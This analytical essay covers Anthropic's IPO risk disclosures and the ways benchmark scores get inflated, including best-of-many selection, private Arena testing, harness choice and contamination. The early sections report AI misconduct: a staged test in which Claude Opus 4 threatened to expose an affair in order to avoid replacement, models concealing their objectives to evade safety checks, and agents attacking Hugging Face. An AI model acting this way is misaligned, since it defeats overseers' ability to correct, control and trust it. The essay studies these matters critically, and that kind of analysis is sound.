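Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing to the SEC on June 1. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the public version's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, cites a count of 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk section, out of about 240,000 in the filing.

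On loss of control, Anthropic warned that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a less familiar concern. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An investor could reasonably take this as a warning about every safety result Anthropic publishes.

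NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* paraphrases Anthropic as saying that its safeguards against misuse might be circumvented, outdated or "inadvertently disabled". Anthropic gave the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that it caught in September 2025 using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cited this year's cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong with autonomous AI. The Alphabet ruling helps explain why a company would include events that have already happened.

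Other warnings are much vaguer than what Anthropic had already published. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid being shut down. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company made clear that it was not alleging Claude behaves this way now. But in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had described a staged test in which the model read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs.

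The two statements are compatible, since a model may do things in a contrived test that it doesn't do in ordinary use. An investor can learn from the prospectus passage only that the danger exists, while the system card gives its frequency and the conditions that produced it. An investor would need the system cards to know whether the problem was getting better or worse.

### What Anthropic says safety is worth

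In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called reliable and secure AI a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it". Yet *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the same draft described the returns on safety investment as unclear and gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company expects the market to reward safety, but apparently hasn't measured whether it does.

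Anthropic was more concrete about costs. It might discover a model's capabilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Its refusal to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects this might make customers delay or drop purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. Those effects would result from limiting how its models are used, though, not from publishing test results.

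Anthropic also listed its candor as a risk. Chakravorti quotes it as saying that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". This is good evidence that a frontier developer takes the legal risk of disclosure seriously, but it doesn't show how large that risk is or whether Anthropic has withheld anything because of it.

Another warning from Anthropic suggests why the market may reward safety too little. The company said that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could cause a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models weren't involved. Its shareholders would then lose money because of a competitor's carelessness. Competitors would likewise share the benefit if Anthropic prevented an accident, much as the sellers in Akerlof's market share the benefit of one another's improvements.

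### Harm to shareholders and to everyone else

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers harm to the public only where it might also hurt Anthropic. He points out that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm AI does to other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the public's interests alongside its shareholders'. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects.

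A prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Several of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, don't seem to involve Anthropic's products, so Anthropic had little reason to include them.

But anyone making that reply concedes his main point. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would be an externality, so securities law can lead companies to disclose a good deal about catastrophic risk without the public learning what it could lose.

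Mowshowitz's complaint is almost the opposite of the one from the newspapers that found the filing alarming. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He believes Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

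Chief executive Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the first day of trading, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If he means it, investors risk delayed products and lost revenue, and a prospectus is a good place to say so plainly. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the offering gave Anthropic a reason to admit dangers but also a reason to say little about what it would give up to avoid them.

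### The first day of trading

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but priced them at $83 on November 18. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors reward candor or ignore risk, because too many other things could have affected it. Nobody can observe what the same company would have fetched with a 20-page risk section. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter, that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and that it had committed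 about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

Amodei had also been making these warnings for years, and the press had reported on the draft prospectus in September, so any effect on what investors would pay probably came mostly before trading began. The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, down from the $2 trillion people had been talking about in early October. But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% over roughly the same period, so even that drop is weak evidence that safety concerns lowered the price.

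A 17% gain on the first day is also unremarkable. American IPOs since 1980 have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day, according to Ritter's data. Any reward investors gave Anthropic would have been in the $83 offer price, because the first-day gain went to the people who got shares at that price. Anthropic gave up about $13.9 billion by selling 980 million shares for $14.17 less than the closing price.

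A warning of human extinction can hardly affect share prices, even if investors take it seriously. Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic killed everyone, its shares and its bonds would perform identically. An investor who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction can't avoid that risk by buying government bonds instead, so the warning gives no reason to prefer one investment to another. Share prices can still reflect lawsuits, recalled models and lost customers.

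Shareholders who want more openness can't vote it through either, because the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Investors can refuse to buy shares, which matters to a company that needs more money, but Anthropic has just raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares to other technology companies.

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft filing in June, but Altman, its chief executive, postponed the offering, probably until next year, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) connects his reluctance to mounting safety risks. The attack may therefore have delayed OpenAI's access to public investors, which would be a considerable cost, though falling AI shares probably also made a listing less attractive. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains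 that SEC procedures let a company keep its draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so outsiders can't yet compare OpenAI's risk factors with Anthropic's.

### How share prices respond to bad news

An event study is a better test than a first day of trading. Researchers take many similar events and compare each company's share return with the return expected from the wider market's movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates how much the news affected the share price.

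In February 2023, Alphabet's market value fell by more than 7%, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. This is the best-known example of investors reacting to an AI error, but it is weak evidence that they respond to safety problems. They were probably worried that Google was losing to Microsoft, which had just shown off its own AI search engine.

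Data breaches provide a larger sample. In a 2021 study, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that American companies lost roughly 1% of their value on average when attackers took customers' financial data. Breaches in which attackers took no such data had no clear effect. This suggests that investors respond to harm when they expect customers to react to it. But a breach is not a dangerous-capability test, and companies often have no choice about disclosing breaches.

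Researchers will struggle to detect an effect of that size for frontier developers. If Anthropic's shares typically moved by 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the margin of error on the average effect would be about 1 percentage point even with 64 separate incidents (2 × 4/√64), which is as large as the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both private during this summer's incidents, so neither had a share price to study.

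### Penalties for exaggerating

Securities law also applies to good news, where enforcement has concentrated on claims about what a company's AI can do. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025, it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders, but it imposed no fine. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contractors were doing the work by hand.

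None of these cases concerned safety, but the same reasoning could apply to a developer that told investors it had run a test when it hadn't. Now that Anthropic is public, lying is more expensive even in a system card, because investors who relied on a statement the company knew was false could sue for fraud.

Securities law may also make system cards less informative. Courts generally treat vague praise, such as a claim to put safety first, as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on, but a claim that a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests is specific enough to be shown false. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the vague claim, just as they prefer a long list of possible risks. In its prospectus, for example, Anthropic refers 42 times to its "Company Purpose" of benefiting humanity, and says it can't assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

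### Disclosure and the cost of capital

Disclosure could also benefit a company by lowering its cost of equity, the return that investors demand. Investors who know less about a company may want a higher return to compensate, which lowers the price they will pay for its shares. In 1997, the accounting scholar Christine Botosan tested this by scoring the voluntary disclosures in the 1990 annual reports of 122 American manufacturers. Among companies that few analysts followed, each additional point on her scale was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower, after she adjusted for company size and market risk.

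A difference like that could be worth a lot. In a standard formula, a share's value is next year's payout divided by the required return minus the growth rate:

value = payout / (*r* − *g*)

If investors require a 10% return and expect 5% growth, cutting the required return to 9.72% raises the value by about 6%, or roughly $90 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic can't count on any such gain. Botosan found no relationship among companies with many analysts, perhaps because the analysts already pass on most of what investors want to know. Few companies attract more attention than Anthropic. Her results are also correlations, and companies with good prospects may have been more willing to talk about those prospects. Finally, she measured ordinary business disclosure, so her results are weak evidence about whether investors value tests for biological weapons.

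The type of disclosure also seems to matter. In a 2002 follow-up, Botosan and Marlene Plumlee found that companies with fuller annual reports had a lower cost of equity, but those with fuller quarterly reports and other timely disclosures had a higher one, possibly because frequent news makes shares more volatile. System cards and incident reports resemble these timely disclosures. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues reported in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts could assess those companies' risks better. Investors therefore seem to use specific warnings, which the law encourages least because it favors long lists.

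## How competition distorts benchmark scores

Newspapers report benchmark scores when a model comes out, so the scores reach many customers and investors who will never read a prospectus or a system card. Leading a table can win a developer customers and help it recruit engineers, as Forlini notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). She adds that OpenAI would like a reputation for the best models before a possible share offering in 2027. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes vendors competing for headlines. There seems to be no public estimate of how much revenue a leaderboard point brings in. The nearest evidence is the laboratory market run by Erlei and colleagues, where participants favored systems with high accuracy scores and couldn't tell which of them were bad.

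Headline scores rarely come with the conditions behind them, including how many times the developer ran the test, what harness it used (the software around the model, such as tools and memory) and whether the questions were in the model's training data. A developer that publishes these conditions mostly gives readers reasons to discount its score.

According to the unraveling argument, a developer that didn't inflate its benchmark score should say so, and readers should then distrust developers that stay silent. This kind of disclosure would partly work, since a developer can release its test harness for others to try. But it can't easily prove that it ran a test only once, because outsiders never see the runs it discarded.

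### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model. Each would average 80% on a benchmark over many runs, but single scores vary around that average by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A single score falls below 81.5% about 93.3% of the time, so the probability that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. If the developer publishes only the best of the ten scores, that score will be above 81.5% about half the time, and its average will also be about 81.5%. Publishing only the best score therefore raises the reported result by about 1.5 standard deviations on average through chance alone, with no improvement in the model.

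| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Some of the gain is real if the variants differ in quality. Suppose their true averages also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best measured score will then be about 2.2 points above the group's average, and about half of that gap will reflect the chosen variant's higher quality. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but the published score still exaggerates by about 1.1 points, and a reader who doesn't know how many variants competed can't correct for it.

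Scores may also change after publication. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's rate of hallucination (stating false things as fact) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, so the drop of almost ten percentage points amounts to four problems.

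OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections so the numbers would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model and the test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. His explanation is at least as plausible as benchmaxxing. Some of the changes favored Anthropic's models, and a later version of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, again gives 4.2% for hallucination and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. The episode is better evidence that a single score is an imprecise measure of a model than it is of deliberate inflation.

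### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Private testing has caused the longest argument at Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

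A lead of 17 points means winning 52.4% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could enter several unreleased variants under aliases, compare their scores, and make only the best one public. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick a lucky result but not how much it gained.

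The team entered two identical copies of one model to measure the possible gain. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which built these models and competes on the leaderboard. They say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

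LMArena has an obvious interest too. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes its best result benefits from that noise. The margins imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. Two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and the best of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

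LMArena has a stronger case when it disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary in their paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the team chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 equally good variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the noise in the team's own experiment. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

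The boost from luck alone is therefore probably 10 to 20 points, which hardly changes how often a model wins. But it can still lift a model past several rivals in the rankings, which newspapers report.

LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes come in after release. This is true of the part that comes from luck, though much of the press coverage appears in the first few days. New votes can't remove the advantage a model gains from training on what Arena visitors like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result doesn't carry over to the Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model. The team says that scores on the two correlate at 98.6%, which makes some carryover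 likely.

Access to Arena data matters if training on it helps. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Their figures put the total share for models with downloadable weights at 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9% for open models. LMArena attributes a figure of 8.8% to the study, but that covers only fully open-source models and leaves out the 29.7% that the study gives for other models with downloadable weights.

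A simpler problem arose in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the Arena but puzzled users, who didn't find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have used a slightly different version in the Arena, "optimized for conversationality". BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted touting scores for a version that differed from the one it gave developers. More votes on that version would not have shown customers how good the released one was. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

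LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Its September 2025 policy lets every developer test several private variants. Scores based on votes from before a model's release are marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the operators had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 officially retired. But LMArena did not adopt the team's two main proposals, to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. A developer can still test many variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones it doesn't like.

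### One model, two harnesses

A developer can gain far more from its choice of harness than from luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well if it completes them in few moves compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

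The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes a long history so the model can keep using it.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

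In a table in its launch post, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which "changes two settings", but doesn't say that the other models ran without it. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the "apples-to-apples comparison" between developers.

On that basis, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, which is still a large improvement, but OpenAI's table makes it look like thirteen times. If the two settings had also tripled Sol's 7.8%, Astra's score would be between four and five times Sol's with OpenAI's harness for both models. OpenAI knew from its own experiment how much the settings helped Sol, so it had good reason to expect the comparison to mislead readers.

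The 99.9% score did mislead people. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. TNW also concedes that OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, since any customer can use the same features. A company that plans to build on OpenAI's own interface may reasonably care more about 99.9% than 62.7%. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $18,817 against $26,098.

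The table is much less useful to a company choosing between Astra and Opus 5. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports scoring 99.95% with Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's own claim, and it may be about the public games, on which Sol also did better than on the hidden ones. If the claim is accurate, the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table mostly reflects the software around the models.

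This case also involved selective reporting. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort and published the best score. ARC Prize's six results with the Provider Adapter harness range from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best came from the third-highest effort level. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6%, which matches the result at the highest level. The change before launch added only 1.3 points, but it gave OpenAI a better figure for headlines.

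ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. A careful reader can therefore compare scores from the same harness, but a developer can still choose which score to advertise.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Contamination and faulty tasks can make a score misleading even if the developer runs the test only once, with an ordinary harness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and tries to repair the code, which is then checked with hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and it became a standard entry in the results tables published with new models. In February 2026, the company stopped using it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

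The auditors picked 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The auditors found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests require a function whose name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function any other name fails.

The auditors chose hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the auditors didn't check the rest. A good programmer who had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

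The flaws also reward contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered from the project's release notes which name the tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much the training raised their scores. Because a model can score only about 84% without memorized answers, the model that has memorized the most is likely to gain the last few points.

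Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point, which fits OpenAI's remark about noise, picking the best of ten variants would have added 1.5 points. At the previous rate of progress, about six points in six months, that gain would have taken six weeks of work.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by human judgement found that 200 of the 731 tasks were broken (27.4%), while a separate panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks, in eight months. At least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks had tests that check too little, which lets an incomplete repair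 pass.

OpenAI tried to avoid contamination in its cybersecurity tests for Astra by building a new version of ExploitBench from software flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drops don't measure contamination, but they do show that a perfect score on an old public test is a poor guide to performance on new problems.

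Audits like these cost a developer money, and its competitors get the results for free. OpenAI says it publishes them because it uses benchmarks to make safety and deployment decisions, and flawed ones could mislead it. That is a reason to do the audits, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would share them. Publishing does help it persuade other developers to switch to better tests, and a company can't usefully compare itself with rivals on a benchmark that only it uses.

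OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to retire the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%, so retiring it took a selling point from a rival. In general, a developer gains when others abandon a benchmark on which it trails, or one where scores are too close together to show how much better its next model is. That explanation has limits, because OpenAI had helped build SWE-bench Verified, reported contamination in its own model, and then had to retract its own recommendation, none of which was good publicity.

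Developers that can afford private tests have a different advantage. OpenAI's Astra table contains several internal benchmarks, on subjects from database work to hallucination. Private questions are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check the results. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that the Astra system card has "barely any details" on the hallucination benchmark and doesn't give the number of questions. Smaller developers lose most when a free public benchmark disappears, because people give less weight to private test scores from little-known companies.

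*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, notes that several of the most cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits. It treats this as a sign that the field is maturing, which seems fair, but the corrections usually come after developers have advertised the scores.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can improve some safety scores without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

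| Safety benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | giving answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting tricks that bypass safety rules | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
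| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They think companies do this partly for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.

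The choice of metric can produce the same effect. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Confidence matches accuracy perfectly in both models, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), because the score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of the mismatch alone.

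An improvement on a safety benchmark can still be valuable when scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer false beliefs does less harm, whatever caused the change. Ren and colleagues' point is about credit, since a developer that would have trained a larger model anyway has done nothing extra for safety. If customers reward higher scores on these benchmarks, they reward developers for what they were already doing. Scores that get worse as models become more capable, such as those on weapons knowledge, take real safety work to improve, but developers have the least commercial reason to publish them.

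Later studies found a weaker connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) measured a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in 21 models, but it shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. A correlation based on only 21 models is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so neither result supports a firm rule. Who built the model seemed to matter more. After adjusting for capability, differences between organizations accounted for roughly a third of the variation in misalignment scores and over half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

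*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, as Ren and colleagues' results would suggest, but in the 3.0 family Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. A developer's own work can evidently change its safety results, so a buyer could learn something from a well-chosen test.

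Some tests can't show which models are safer because too many models get full marks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that 11 of 22 models refused every request in one standard set of harmful prompts. These models' scores differed only after the researchers added published jailbreak techniques. A developer could truthfully report a 100% refusal rate on the plain version without showing that its model is safer than the ten others with the same score.

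Even a test that distinguishes between models may miss much of the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on who uses a model and in what setting. It gives the example of knowledge that helps both a chemistry student and someone who wants to cause harm.

### How much buyers should trust a score

If every developer inflated its scores by the same amount, buyers could simply subtract it. The trouble is that the amounts differ and buyers can't see them. How far a sensible buyer should adjust an estimate of quality for each point of score depends on how much of the variation in scores is real:

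weight = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

Suppose the true scores of leading models vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The weight buyers give a reported score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences, which is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A developer that makes its model 1 point better therefore raises buyers' estimates by 0.8 points. If developers also inflate their scores by unknown amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight falls to 4 / (4 + 1 + 9), or about 0.29. The developer then gets just over a third of the previous reward for the same improvement.

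Inflating a score by one point raises buyers' estimates by 0.29, the same as a one-point improvement in quality. Testing a few more variants usually costs much less than building a better model, so developers will tend to inflate their scores. A developer that refuses to do so will look worse than it is. This is the adverse selection Akerlof described, except that buyers here have a misleading score to go by.

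These figures are only an illustration, and large differences between models can remain even when scores are heavily distorted. Luck can't plausibly explain Astra's lead over Sol with the same harness, 62.7% to 7.8%. Buyers should be much more cautious about close results. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 and Sol scores 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure from an outside firm, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

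An inflated safety score may go uncorrected for much longer than an inflated coding score, because customers can't check it by trying the model.

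## Benchmark documentation, outside testing and who pays for them

Customers who can't judge a model's safety by using it can read how the developer tested it, or rely on someone outside the company to repeat the test. Documentation and outside testing both cost money. Rival developers, customers and the public all benefit from a trustworthy score but usually pay nothing towards it, while the developers that do pay have a stake in the result.

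### What a reader needs to check a score

To check a score, a reader needs to know what the benchmark measures, how its makers wrote the tasks and score the answers, which errors they know about and who funded them. The reader also needs details of the run: the versions of the model and the benchmark, the harness, the prompt, the number of attempts and how much the score would vary across repeated runs. The makers can document the benchmark once for everybody, but only whoever ran the test can provide the details of the run.

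Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to compile records like this for three models from public material. One was Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, which scored 62.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. They couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method, and their format has no entries for uncertainty, known errors or funding. A fuller record of the same score looks like this:

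| Entry | Gemini Flash 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| What it measures | Reasoning, through graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry |
| Origin of the tasks | Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists checked them |
| Version | The "Diamond" subset of GPQA |
| Scoring formula | Missing |
| Harness and prompt | Missing |
| Number of attempts | Missing |
| Uncertainty | Missing |
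| Known errors | Not given with the score |
| Funding of the benchmark | Not given with the score |

A careful reader can work out some of this. Since 123 correct answers out of 198 is 62.1%, the score is probably the plain share of correct answers. The standard error is then √(0.621 × 0.379 / 198), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 55% to 69%. A rival model that scored 58% might be just as good. But the reader can't tell what prompt was used, or whether the model answered each question once or answered it many times and was scored on its most common answer.

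Developers that are more open leave fewer gaps in their documentation, though not always on safety. Dhar and colleagues found the metric for every capability score of OLMo 2, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, after a lot of cross-checking. But the safety result was a single average of 80.6 over six datasets, which a model could reach by scoring 96.7 on five and zero on the sixth. They found no safety evaluation for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base.

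Even a complete record doesn't show how a model will perform for real users. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a study in which models identified medical conditions correctly 95% of the time from complete descriptions by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients and to 64% when patients gave the information in conversation. When patients reached their own conclusion with the model's help, only 34% got it right. A better benchmark could have revealed the first two drops, but the last one took a trial with people to find. Raman and colleagues therefore want benchmark makers to state assumptions such as who writes the questions and who makes the final decision.

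### Four proposals for better records

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) graded 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and interviews. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark. Each criterion earned a benchmark 15 points if fully met, 10 if partly met, 5 if the benchmark's makers acknowledged it but didn't address it, and zero otherwise. The researchers consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

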